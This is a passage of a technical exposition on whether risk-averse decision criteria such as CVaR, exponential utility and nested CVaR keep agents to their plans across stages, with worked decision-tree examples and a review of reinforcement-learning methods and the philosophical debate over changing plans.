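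- gamble: 0.9e^(−2γ) + 0.1 × [0.1e^(2γ) + 0.9e^(−γ)]
- safe option: 0.9e^(−2γ) + 0.1 × 1

The good branch contributes the first term, which is the same for both plans. Cancelling it and dividing by 0.1 leaves a comparison between 0.1e^(2γ) + 0.9e^(−γ) and 1. These are the average penalties of the gamble and the safe option inside the bad branch, so the agent compares the same two numbers before and after the first outcome. They are equal at γ ≈ 0.93. The agent gambles at both moments if its γ is lower than this and plays safe at both if it is higher.

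The formula −(1/γ) ln E[e^(−γX)] converts the average penalty back into a return, the certain amount the agent values as much as X. This amount approaches the mean of X as γ approaches 0 and the worst case as γ grows.

The agent has to keep the same γ, as *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows for agents whose γ may vary with time and information. If γ were 0.5 at the start and 2 in the bad branch, the agent would plan to gamble in that branch but play safe on reaching it. A constant γ prevents this reversal because γ applies to the returns, which don't change when the agent learns the first outcome. Keeping α constant causes the reversal, since α is a share of the probability and covers different outcomes once the good branch is ruled out.

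An agent that minimizes its average shortfall below a fixed target also keeps to its plan, for the same reason as a CVaR agent that keeps its threshold. A fixed target can be easier to justify, because the CVaR threshold depends on branches the agent may never enter. For example, an agent that must repay a debt of 1 can set its target at 1 before it sees any decision tree, and that target still makes sense in the bad branch.

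These are the values for the main example, with shortfalls written as negative numbers so that higher is always better:

| Criterion | Gamble, at the start | Safe option, at the start | Gamble, in the bad branch | Safe option, in the bad branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.87 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Worst case | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.68 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Exponential, γ = 2 | 0.28 | 1.08 | −0.86 | 0 |
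| Shortfall below 1 | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Only the last row changes its ranking.

### The independence axiom

The mean, exponential utility and average shortfall are all forms of expected utility, in which the agent gives each return a number and maximizes the average of those numbers. The good branch then always adds the same term to both plans. The axiom behind this property is *independence*, under which an agent that prefers lottery A to lottery B must also prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any third lottery C and any p above 0.

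CVaR violates this axiom in the main example. Let A be the safe option, B the gamble and C a certain return of 2. On their own, A has a CVaR of 0 and B has a CVaR of −2, so the agent prefers A. Each of the two plans gives a 90% chance of C and a 10% chance of either A or B. The plan with A has a CVaR of 0 and the plan with B has a CVaR of 0.7, so the agent prefers the plan with B.

The re-evaluating agent compares the mixtures when it plans and the plain lotteries when it reaches the choice. So if a tree has a choice in only one branch, and the agent reuses a criterion that depends only on the distribution of outcomes, any reversal violates independence. Any strict violation of independence can also be turned into a reversal in such a tree by letting chance first decide whether the agent gets C or a choice between A and B.

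*Conditional non-expected utility preferences induced by mixture of lotteries* describes the common lottery C as inducing a new preference relation over A and B. In the main example, this relation ranks A and B by their means because the effective level is 1.

The best-known violation of independence goes in the other direction. In 1953, Maurice Allais proposed two choices:

- $100 million for certain, or a 98% chance of $500 million
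- a 1% chance of $100 million, or a 0.98% chance of $500 million

Allais expected many people to take the certain $100 million in the first choice and the chance of $500 million in the second. The second choice is the first mixed with a 99% chance of nothing, so adding that chance makes these people more willing to take the risk. It makes a CVaR agent more cautious, because the added zeros fill the tail first. CVaR therefore doesn't explain Allais's pattern, though both violate the independence axiom.

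An agent that breaks the axiom reverses its plan only if it also judges the rest of the tree as a new problem, an assumption Machina called consequentialism.

### Which criteria are left

CVaR is coherent and depends only on the distribution of returns. Pflug and Pichler conclude that, among criteria with these two properties, an agent can reuse only the mean and the worst case unchanged after the first outcome.

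Even a weighted average of those two can reverse. Suppose the agent in the main example puts weight 0.1 on the worst case and 0.9 on the mean. At the start, playing safe is worth 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.62 and gambling is worth 0.9 × 1.87 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.483, so the agent plans to play safe. In the bad branch, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.43 and the safe option 0, so the agent gambles. The same reversal occurs for any weight on the worst case between about 0.034 and 0.259. The CVaR agent reverses in the opposite direction, from gambling to playing safe. The weighted average reverses because the worst case of −2 counts just as much at the start as in the branch, while the gamble's advantage in the mean is only a tenth as large at the start.

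Pflug and Pichler's own example works for every weight strictly between 0 and 1. With equal weights, and in gains, it has two equally likely branches:

| | Y | Y′ |
|---|---|---|
| Returns in the upper branch | 1.5 or −0.5 | 0.5 or −0.5 |
| Returns in the lower branch | 6 or −2 | 0.5 or −0.5 |
| Value at the start | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| Value in either branch | 0 | −0.25 |

The agent prefers Y′ at the start and Y after either outcome. If it can choose separately in each branch, its best plan is Y in the upper branch and Y′ in the lower, worth −0.125. It then switches to Y in the lower branch and ends up with −0.375. The investor who cared about both average wealth and CVaR had an objective of this kind, because CVaR at α = 0.05 was the worst case in that two-period problem.

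Every other coherent criterion can be written as the lowest value over a set of weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. Pflug and Pichler use this to construct a counterexample, assuming that every weighted average in the set puts some minimum weight on levels away from both 0 and 1, and that the weight on levels very close to 0 vanishes. CVaR at any single level strictly between 0 and 1 meets both conditions. An average of the worst case and CVaR at 0.5 does not, so this argument alone doesn't rule out every other coherent criterion.

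Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove a theorem that does, and it starts from different assumptions. They don't require coherence, and they don't require the agent to reuse its original criterion. Their conditions are:

- At the start, the value of a return depends only on its distribution.
- Adding a certain amount to a return adds that amount to its value, and a return that is at least as high in every case is worth at least as much.
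- Any possible loss, with no compensating gain, makes the value negative.
- After each outcome, the value depends only on what can still happen, and applying the original criterion to these later values gives the value at the start.

Only the exponential criteria satisfy all of this, with the mean and the worst case as limits. γ can also be negative, for an agent that likes risk. The later criteria are then exponential too, with the same γ. If the second condition no longer requires certain amounts to add up, a counterpart of the theorem allows expected utility with any continuous, strictly increasing utility function, under some further technical conditions.

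Kupper and Schachermayer's proof builds distributions out of tiny coin flips. For a fair flip that wins or loses ε, there is a certain amount η that makes the flip plus η worth 0 to the agent. The agent's criterion depends only on the distribution of outcomes, so η is the same for later flips. The agent's value today can also be computed from its values at later stages, so a series of such flips is still worth 0, even if the agent stops at a point that depends on the results so far. Some exponential criterion gives the same η. As ε shrinks, series with suitable stopping points can approximate any distribution, and the agent's criterion has to agree with an exponential one on all of them.

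CVaR at α = 0.1 fails this test. The worst tenth of a fair coin flip consists entirely of losses, so η equals ε, as it does for the worst-case criterion. A consistent agent that valued every flip this way would have to value everything by its worst case. But the plan to gamble has a static CVaR of 0.7, while its worst case is −2.

The original theorem assumes infinitely many stages, with fresh continuous randomness at each one. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) prove in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that two stages are enough. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* similarly shows that, among coherent criteria on trees with finitely many outcomes, only the mean and the worst case give a value that depends solely on the overall distribution when applied stage by stage. None of these theorems implies that an excluded criterion reverses in every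 tree.

The two lists of surviving criteria differ because a coherent criterion must also scale, meaning that doubling every return doubles its value. Exponential utility doesn't scale. With γ = 0.5, the agent gambles in the main example. If every return is four times as large, the gamble loses 8 or wins 4, and the same agent plays safe, as an agent with γ = 2 would at the original stakes. Multiplying the returns by any factor has the same effect on choices as multiplying γ by that factor. The criterion therefore scales only if multiplication leaves γ unchanged, which is true only for γ = 0 (the mean) and γ = ∞ (the worst case).

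Giving up scaling may matter little, since many people would accept a gamble over two dollars and refuse one with the same odds over two million. But an agent with exponential utility needs a γ suited to its stakes, while a CVaR agent can use α = 0.1 at either scale.

Other utility functions require the agent to keep counting what it has already earned. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility has 3 in total when it reaches the bad branch. It gambles, since losing would leave it with 1. If 0.99 of the 3 came from the first stage and the agent leaves that out, it counts only 2.01. A loss would then seem to leave it with 0.01, so it plays safe and breaks its plan. Agents with exponential utility, like CVaR agents, make the same choice whether or not they count earlier earnings.

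### Nested CVaR

Under Kupper and Schachermayer's first condition, the value of a return cannot depend on when the agent learns the outcome. Beiglböck and colleagues argue that this is a strong requirement when information arrives in stages, because two returns can have the same distribution even if the agent learns one early and the other only at the end. If the value may also depend on this timing, many more criteria are consistent. Each one applies a distribution-based criterion at the last stage, then another to the resulting values one stage earlier, and so on back to the start. Nested CVaR is one of these criteria.

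In the main example at α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the branch values comes entirely from the bad branch, so each plan's value is its conditional CVaR in that branch, which is −2 for gambling and 0 for playing safe. The agent therefore plans to play safe, and does so if the bad branch occurs.

The nested agent avoids the reversal by never planning to gamble. In this tree it behaves like the re-evaluating agent, and by the static standard it also gives up 0.7. It does better than the re-evaluating agent when there is an earlier decision to make, because it doesn't prepare for a bet it will later refuse.

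The nested CVaR of a plan depends on when chance settles its return. If chance settled the whole return of the plan to gamble in one step, with probabilities 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 for −2, 1 and 2, its nested CVaR would be 0.7, the same as its static CVaR. Splitting the same distribution into two steps lowers the value to −2, because the agent can reweight the probabilities at each step. The reweighted probabilities can be combined freely across stages, a property called stability under pasting.

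Shapiro and Pichler interpret nested values as insurance premiums. At each stage the agent buys insurance for the next period only, and the nested value reflects the total of these premiums. On this reading, a small risk that takes several stages to materialize is expensive to insure because the agent pays a premium at every stage.

Gagne and Dayan extend their tree to show how expensive this can become. They bring back the first action that returns −4 for certain. They also give both options in the bad branch a 10% chance of leading to a further state, D. From D, the agent reaches another state, E, with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets 0. In E, it gets −5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. If the agent avoids the certain −4 and plans to play safe, the nested values at α = 0.1 are:

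| Where the agent is | What can happen next | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| State E | −5 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | −5 |
| State D | E with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | −5 |
| Bad branch, safe option | D with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | −5 |
| Start | bad branch with probability 0.1, otherwise 2 | −5 |

The agent takes the certain −4 because it is better than −5. At the start, however, the return of −5 has a probability of only 1 in 10,000, and the rejected plan has a mean of almost 1.8 and a static CVaR of −0.005. Nested CVaR multiplies the probability of the −5 by 10 at each of the four steps, or by 10,000 in total, while static CVaR can multiply it by at most 10.

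With two more steps of the same kind, the −5 would have a probability of 1 in a million, and the agent would still take the certain −4. If the −5 could instead occur at the first step with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it would hardly affect the decision. This risk measure therefore has the drawback that an agent's willingness to act can depend on whether someone models a year as one stage or twelve.

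Much of nested CVaR's severity in this tree comes from using a level of 0.1 when each unlucky step also has a probability of 0.1. At a level of √0.1, about 0.316, the same plan has a nested CVaR of about 1.3, and the agent turns down the certain −4. Nested CVaR is consistent at any level, so a user who finds it too cautious can raise the level without bringing back the reversal.

### Ties and strict monotonicity

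Nested CVaR rules out reversals, but an agent using it can still drop a plan that tied for best. If the good branch of the main example again offers a choice between 2 and 3, the two plans tie under nested CVaR at α = 0.1, as they did under static CVaR. An agent that plans to take 2 will then switch to 3 when it reaches that branch.

A problem evaluated stage by stage can still have optimal plans that are not time consistent, though researchers used to believe otherwise. Shapiro and Ugurlu show this in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* with the earlier worst-case example, in which the agent picks numbers between 1 and 2. They note that the example also works for nested CVaR at any α below 1/2, because each stage has only two equally likely outcomes and CVaR then equals the worst case.

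The missing condition is *strict monotonicity*, which means that improving the return in any case with positive probability must raise the value. A coherent criterion is strictly monotone exactly when the weights that produce its value are always positive on every outcome. The mean gives every outcome a weight of 1, but CVaR gives a weight of 0 to outcomes above the tail. Shapiro and Pichler prove that every optimal plan is time consistent if the criterion at every stage is strictly monotone.

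A small change to nested CVaR meets this condition. If the agent puts 99% weight on CVaR and 1% on the mean at each stage, taking 3 in the good branch is strictly better than taking 2, even when evaluated from the start. An agent that keeps plain nested CVaR can instead work backward, choosing the best option in each branch before it considers the first stage. It will then plan to take 3, because 3 is better than 2 within the good branch.

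## Keeping the plan or planning around the reversal

An agent with a static CVaR objective can avoid the planning loss of 0.7 in the main example only if it carries some record of the original problem into the bad branch. This record can be its threshold or its effective level. An agent that carries neither can still predict that it will play safe in the bad branch and choose its first move accordingly.

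### Carrying the threshold forward

A CVaR agent that keeps its original threshold b never abandons a strictly best plan, but first it has to find the right threshold. In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott gave a method that does this for any number of stages. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, restate it for returns. The method treats the threshold as part of the agent's situation, alongside its place in the tree:

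1. Pick a starting threshold b.
2. Subtract each reward from b as it arrives. What remains is the amount the agent still needs in order to avoid a shortfall.
3. At the end, any positive remainder is the shortfall. Work backward from there to find the choices that make the average shortfall as small as possible.
4. Do this for every starting threshold, and keep the one for which b minus the average shortfall divided by α is highest.

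The third step involves only an ordinary average, so working backward is safe. In the main example every return arrives at the end, so b does not change before the last choice. At α = 0.1, the method gives:

| Starting threshold b | Best choice in the bad branch | Average shortfall in that branch | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe option | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | gamble | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | gamble | 0.3 | 0.7 |
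| 2 | gamble | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | gamble | 2.3 | −8.3 |

The highest value is 0.7. The agent can therefore start with b = 1, carry it into the bad branch, and gamble as planned.

The subtraction matters when some of the return arrives early. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 on entering the bad branch, and every later return there is 1 higher to compensate. The safe option then returns 1, and the gamble returns −1 or 2. Subtracting the −1 raises b from 1 to 2, so the average shortfall is still 0.3 for the gamble and 1 for the safe option. If the agent didn't update b, the safe option would have no shortfall and the agent would choose it. An agent that carries a threshold therefore has to account for past rewards, which the re-evaluating agent can ignore.

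*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) calls the carried quantity a "stock". The agent uses the stock to determine how a later choice would affect the original distribution of returns. It needs to know this to stay consistent with its static objective.

The average shortfalls in the table do not depend on α, which is used only in the last step. At α = 0.05, the same shortfalls give a best value of 0.4 at b = 1, so the agent gambles. At α = 0.02, the best value is 0 at b = 0, so it plays safe. Muni and colleagues accordingly say that a single run of their algorithm solves the problem for all levels. In Bäuerle and Ott's method, each level needs its own starting threshold, but one set of calculations gives them all, although Godbout and Durand describe the method as limited to one starting level.

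The method has practical drawbacks. The threshold can be any number, so a computer has to approximate it with a grid. The shortfall also counts only at the end, so an agent that learns by trial and error gets no feedback along the way. Muni and colleagues show that in tasks that never end, the original recursion can settle on a value of zero everywhere, which gives the agent no basis for choosing an action.

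Their remedy is to reward the agent at every step for reducing its shortfall. With b = 1 in the main example, winning the gamble reduces the shortfall from 1 to 0 and earns 1. Losing raises it to 3 and earns −2. The safe option leaves it at 1 and earns 0. The gamble earns 0.7 on average, so the agent takes it. Without discounting, these rewards add up over a run to the starting shortfall minus the final one, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

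### Carrying the level forward

In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed carrying the effective level instead. A level always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the returns are, so one grid of levels suits every problem. When the agent enters a branch, it multiplies its level by the branch's weight in the decomposition theorem. In the main example, this raises the level from 0.1 to 1, so the agent gambles. Gagne and Dayan call this the precommitted approach.

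The method gives the correct static CVaR for a plan that is already fixed. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a new proof of this but also shows that the method can fail when an agent uses it to find a plan.

The failure comes from the order of the steps. The static CVaR of a plan is the lowest total over all ways of dividing the tail among the branches, so the agent should find each plan's lowest total and then compare plans. Chow's method instead finds the best option in a branch at every possible level, and then looks for the division with the lowest total. In effect, it lets the agent see how the tail is divided before choosing an option. A real agent can't see this, so the method can overestimate the CVaR the agent can achieve.

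In the main example, the overestimate is zero. Inside the bad branch, the safe option is best at levels below 0.3 and the gamble is best at levels above 0.3. The lowest total is 0.7, at level 1, which matches the value of the best plan. But if the good branch returns 0.5 instead of 2, the lowest total is 0.35, at level 0.3, while the best plan is worth 0.25. The gamble and the safe option tie at level 0.3, so the method might recommend the safe option, which is worth 0.

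Hau and colleagues give an example in which breaking the tie differently would not help. There are two equally likely branches, and α = 0.5. One branch returns 200. In the other, the agent has three actions:

- A returns 600 with probability 0.75 and −600 with probability 0.25.
- B returns 0 for certain.
- C returns 400 or −100 with equal probability.

These are the totals for each action, depending on the level inside the branch with the choice:

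| Level in the branch | A | B | C | Best action's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 150 | 125 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 150 | 300 |

The lowest number in an action's column is its static CVaR, which is 0 for A, 0 for B and 50 for C, so the agent should choose C. The method instead takes the lowest number in the last column, which is 100, at level 0.5. A and B tie at that level, so the method recommends one of them, and the agent expects a CVaR of 100 but gets 0. The method never recommends C, because C is not the best action at any level.

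A finer grid of levels would not help, and the loss has no upper limit. If A won or lost 6,000 instead of 600, the method would still give a value of 100, but an agent that took A would have a static CVaR of −1,350. Hau and colleagues add that such failures can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1. Their result contradicts optimality claims in several papers that built on Chow's method, and it affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues suspect that the error went unnoticed because the method correctly evaluates a fixed plan.

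The threshold method solves this example correctly. With b = 200, the average shortfall in the branch is 200 for A, 200 for B and 150 for C, so the agent chooses C. Carrying a level also works if the objective is value-at-risk instead of CVaR, because the corresponding formula takes the highest value over the possible divisions of the tail, not the lowest, and two maximizations can be done in either order.

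### Why the carried level misleads

Godbout and Durand trace the failure to a contradiction in the recommended policy. In Hau's example, that policy takes A at levels above 0.5 and B at levels up to 0.5. The method carries a level of 0.5 into the branch, so the agent takes B. But once the agent takes B, the worst half of the distribution consists entirely of zeros from that branch, so the true level there is 1, at which the policy would have taken A.

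They prove that, in general, the method's value for a policy is never below the policy's true static CVaR, and that the two are equal exactly when the levels can be assigned without such a contradiction. The method evaluates fixed plans correctly because a policy that ignores the level can't produce a contradiction. It also evaluates some policies that use the level correctly. For example, a policy that takes C at levels of 0.5 and above, and B below that, gets a value of 50, which is correct and the best achievable. The search doesn't choose this policy because the contradictory one appears to be worth 100.

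Chow and colleagues had also hoped that one policy, with actions that depend on the carried level, could serve every starting level. Godbout and Durand prove that this is impossible in general, again using Hau's example. The first three columns below are from their proof, and the last adds the threshold that goes with each plan:

| Starting level α | Best action | Effective level in the branch | Threshold |
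|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | B | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | C | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.75 | A | 0.5 | 600 |

An agent that knows only that it is in this branch with a level of 0.5 can't tell which of the three actions to take. If it also knows the threshold, it can tell the three cases apart, and the right action in each case is the one with the smallest average shortfall.

Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. They still find carrying risk levels forward useful in practice, because a range from 0 to 1 is much easier to handle than an unbounded threshold. But they leave open how to find the best policy reliably.

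### Foreseeing the change of mind

Some agents can foresee that the choice will look different after a bad first outcome but still can't hold themselves to the original plan. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz considered people with this problem, whose discounting of the future makes them break their resolutions. He proposed that they work out which plans they would actually follow and choose the best of those.

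This strategy makes a difference in the main example only if we add an earlier choice. Suppose that at the start, the agent can either enter the tree or take a guaranteed 0.5 and stop.

A *naive* agent does not foresee that it will re-evaluate in the bad branch. It expects 0.7 from the plan to gamble, so it enters the tree instead of taking the 0.5. It plays safe if it reaches the bad branch, so its static CVaR is 0. A *foresighted* agent also re-evaluates, but it foresees that it would play safe in the bad branch. It concludes that entering the tree is worth 0 and takes the 0.5.

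| Agent | First choice | Choice in the bad branch | Static CVaR it expects | Static CVaR it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries its threshold | enter | gamble | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Naive | enter | safe option | 0.7 | 0 |
| Foresighted | take 0.5 | never reached | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Foresight recovers 0.5 of the 0.7 that the naive agent loses. The amount recovered depends on the certain alternative. If that were 0.1, the foresighted agent would still take it, but would recover only 0.1. In a two-stage tree, foresight never makes the static CVaR worse, because both agents behave the same way at the second stage and the foresighted one picks the best first move given that behavior. Foresight can look worse by other standards, such as average return. Entering the tree and playing safe returns 1.8 on average, and the foresighted agent gives this up for a certain 0.5.

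An agent that uses nested CVaR would also take the 0.5, because it too values the tree at 0. The two agents choose differently if the bad branch offers only the gamble. The foresighted agent then has no alternative to switch to later, so it values the tree at its static CVaR of 0.7 and enters. The nested agent values the tree at −2 and takes the 0.5.

The foresighted agent would therefore also be better off, by its original standard, without the safe option. It would pay up to 0.2 in advance to have that option removed, since 0.7 − 0.2 equals the 0.5 it could get anyway. If the certain 0.5 were not available, it would pay up to 0.7. Alternatively, it could sign a contract that fines it 2.1 for playing safe, just above what it would lose by sticking to the plan. It would then gamble and never pay the fine. The naive agent sees no reason to sign, because it already expects to gamble. Gagne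 and Dayan warn that inconsistency can force agents into commitments that are expensive and may not be optimal, and paying 0.2 to lose an option is a small example.

### Three agents above a lava pit

Human choice data do not yet show which kind of agent people resemble. Gagne and Dayan refitted their two-stage laboratory task with the precommitted and nested versions of CVaR and got results equivalent to those for the re-evaluating version. The task was too simple to distinguish the three versions, so in 2021 they designed a simulation that could distinguish them.

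The agent starts in the top left corner of a small grid and moves left or right. Leaving on the right side is the goal and returns 3, while leaving on the left side amounts to quitting and returns −2. Any move may make the agent slip down a row, and falling off the bottom into a lava pit returns −15. A move to the right is twice as likely to cause a slip as a move to the left.

At α = 0.18, the three agents behave differently:

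- The precommitted agent heads for the goal from every square, even in the bottom row.
- The re-evaluating agent sets out for the goal, but turns around and tries to quit if it slips into the second or third row.
- The nested agent quits from the start.

The precommitted agent would have headed left if it had started in the bottom row at the same α. But after a slip it keeps going right, because the low rows are already part of the tail of the original distribution, so its effective level there is higher. Gagne and Dayan write that it takes the riskier decisions "for the sake of its former self". The re-evaluating agent becomes more cautious than planned after bad luck, as in the main example.

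At much lower or higher levels the differences mostly disappear, and all three agents either quit from the start or pursue the goal throughout. Gagne and Dayan calculated the precommitted policy with Chow's level method, two years before Hau and colleagues showed that the method can miss the best plan. Gagne and Dayan report that continuing toward the goal gives a higher static CVaR than turning back, so the contrast with the re-evaluating agent holds even if another policy has a higher one.

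They also suggest an experiment on commitment, in which people could buy insurance at the outset against one or more unlucky slips. Comparing what people pay in advance with what they do after a slip would show whether they foresee that they will change their minds.

### What learning agents do now

In recent reinforcement learning research on static CVaR, the agent usually carries the threshold or something equivalent to it. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that an agent can get arbitrarily close to the best static CVaR by tracking its accumulated return and searching a grid for the best starting value. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to rewards that an agent infers from people's judgments, some of which are corrupted. The agent carries b from step to step and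 subtracts each inferred reward from it.

*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) deals with tasks in which the agent decides only when to stop and receives a single reward when it does. There are no earlier rewards to track, so the method needs no extra variable for them. The main example is similar, since its threshold stays the same until the final return.

Another approach, called policy gradient, avoids working backward. The agent tries out a complete policy many times, looks at the worst fraction α of the runs, and adjusts the policy to improve them. Once trained, it carries out the learned policy without re-evaluating it. But learning can stall, because, as *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* points out, the usual gradient estimate ignores every run above the tail and can vanish when all the runs in the tail have the same return. In the main example, if an agent has always played safe, its worst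 tenth of runs all return 0, so the estimate doesn't move its policy toward the gamble. Muni and colleagues add that most of these methods consider only policies that depend on the agent's current state, which isn't enough for static CVaR when the best action also depends on earlier rewards.

Agents that reapply CVaR in each state are still used, at least in robotics. They generally rely on distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of only the average. In each state, the agent takes the action whose distribution has the highest CVaR. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) calls this use of CVaR "a common approach" and cites work on walking robots, pursuit and navigation. An earlier paper from the same group, *Quantile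 Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also describes CVaR as a common choice for making such agents cautious.

Whether these agents are naive or foresighted depends on their training. Some learn the return distributions while choosing actions by the average, and apply CVaR only once they are deployed. In the main example with the certain 0.5, such an agent learns to expect the gamble in the bad branch, because the gamble has the higher average. It therefore expects a CVaR of 0.7 from the tree and enters. Once deployed, it applies CVaR in the bad branch and plays safe, just like the naive agent.

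Other agents already choose by CVaR during training. They learn that they will choose the safe option after the bad branch, so they value the tree at 0 and take the 0.5 instead. They behave like Strotz's foresighted planner without explicitly reasoning about their future choices.

Even then, they don't reach the static optimum of 0.7. They don't maximize nested CVaR either, because they would enter the tree if the bad branch offered only the gamble. Muni and colleagues cite a general result from 2022, in which Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik showed that the policies these methods learn are optimal for neither objective. Lim and Malik proposed a repair in which the agent updates a threshold as it goes. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that they did not prove that learning converges. It also objects that the agent estimates the threshold from its own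 learned distribution, so errors in that distribution can lead it away from the best policy. According to *Beyond CVaR*, Lim and Malik's analysis covers only problems in which the best policy needs no extra variable.

Some navigation systems change α as they go, but for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that lowers α when an obstacle is near, so that the vehicle becomes more careful. In the main example, the effective level moves the other way, from 0.1 up to 1 after the bad outcome. Lowering α near danger can create a reversal where a fixed level would not. At α = 0.4, the agent in the main example plans to gamble and does so. If it lowered α to 0.2 on entering the bad branch, it would play safe instead, and its static CVaR would drop from 1.675 to 1.5. This is a loss only for a designer who wants the highest static CVaR over the whole trip, and someone who mainly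 wants a boat to slow down near rocks may not want that.

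## Whether changing the plan is a mistake

In the bad branch of the main example, the re-evaluating agent takes a certain 0 over a gamble that could cost it 2. Taken alone, this is an ordinary cautious choice. It looks odd only because the agent had planned to gamble. Three claims about the agent are each attractive:

- CVaR at level 0.1 expresses what the agent wants.
- In the bad branch, the agent should choose as it would if the branch were the whole problem.
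- The agent should make the same choice whether it decides before or after it learns the branch.

An agent with this CVaR gambles if it has to decide before it learns the branch, but plays safe if it treats the branch as the whole problem. Anyone who defends re-evaluating therefore has to accept that the timing of a choice can matter, while keeping the plan makes sense only if the right choice can depend on more than what lies ahead. Someone who can accept neither has to give up CVaR as a statement of what the agent wants.

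### Scenarios that can no longer happen

Shapiro's principle is that the best decision should not depend on scenarios already ruled out. This favors re-evaluating the plan in the bad branch, where a return of 2 is no longer possible. Shapiro presents the principle alongside the undisputed rule that a decision can't depend on what the agent will observe only later.

Although no agent can use information it doesn't have yet, an agent can easily break Shapiro's principle, as Shapiro concedes. For example, it can keep its original threshold after a bad first outcome. The principle is therefore a claim about what makes a decision good, and it needs an argument.

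One argument for changing the plan involves two agents in the bad branch. Both have α = 0.1 and choose between a certain 0 and the same gamble. The first is in the main example, where the good branch would have returned 2. The second is in a tree whose good branch would have returned 0, so it planned to take the certain 0. If both keep their plans, the first gambles and the second doesn't, although their futures are identical. They differ only in what they would have received in the good branch, which neither can now reach.

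The advice to keep the plan also depends on when the planning began. Suppose that before entering the main example, the agent had to survive a lottery with a 9% chance of ending at −10. In 10,000 runs, the worst tenth is 1,000 runs. Of these, 900 end at −10, and the other 100 come from the main example. If the agent gambles in the bad branch, these 100 runs are 91 losses and 9 wins, which total −173, while 100 runs of the safe option total 0. An agent that made its plan before the lottery would therefore play safe in the bad branch, and one that made its plan just after surviving it would gamble. Anyone who recommends keeping the plan has to specify when the plan was made, and the definition of CVaR doesn't determine the right starting date. An agent that re-evaluates in the bad branch can choose without knowing any of this history.

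The economist Peter Hammond treated the question more formally in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Hammond, 1988). He studied rules that pick out the acceptable choices at every point of every finite decision tree. Two of his premises bear on the reversal. *Consistency* requires the rule to recommend the same choices for the rest of a tree as it would if the rest were a separate problem. *Consequentialism* requires that if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behavior leads to the same consequences in both, even if the trees have different shapes. (Machina used "consequentialism" for something closer to Hammond's consistency.) Hammond proved that a rule with both properties must maximize expected utility, provided that small changes in the odds never make an acceptable choice abruptly unacceptable.

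The re-evaluating agent meets only half of Hammond's standard, although people often cite him in support of ignoring the past. It satisfies consistency by definition, but it violates consequentialism because it can reach the same two distributions of returns whether it chooses before or after the first outcome, and it ends up with a different one in each case. An agent that keeps its plan satisfies consequentialism, since it gets the same distribution either way, but it violates consistency because in the bad branch it makes a choice that it would reject if the branch stood alone. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, later recast the argument around consequences that an agent can foresee regretting, which fairly describes the position of a CVaR agent that foresees its own reversal.

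### Risks already borne

The simplest case for keeping the plan is that the agent has already counted the risk. At the start, it weighed the gamble's losses against everything else that could happen and decided that the wins were worth them. When it re-evaluates in the bad branch, it counts those losses again.

Pflug and Pichler treat changing the plan as a mistake. They warn that using the same risk measure at every stage can lead to "contradicting, conflicting, and even wrong decisions". To stay consistent with its original goal, they argue, the agent must let partial information change its preferences among the remaining options. But such decisions are wrong only by the standard of the original objective, and the dispute is about whether the agent should still follow that objective after a bad first outcome. Their corrected criterion also depends on the particular problem, so the agent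 can't state it in advance as a general attitude to risk.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that when an agent's preferences violate independence, a risk it bore should still count in its later choices, even if the risk didn't materialize. The risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it isn't irrelevant. Similarly, a person who has eaten dinner no longer has the food, but having eaten still affects what they want next.

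In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another. If the mother treated this as a fresh problem, she would have to agree after this toss and every later one, because she would still prefer tossing a coin to simply handing over the treat. She can reasonably refuse because Benjamin has had his chance.

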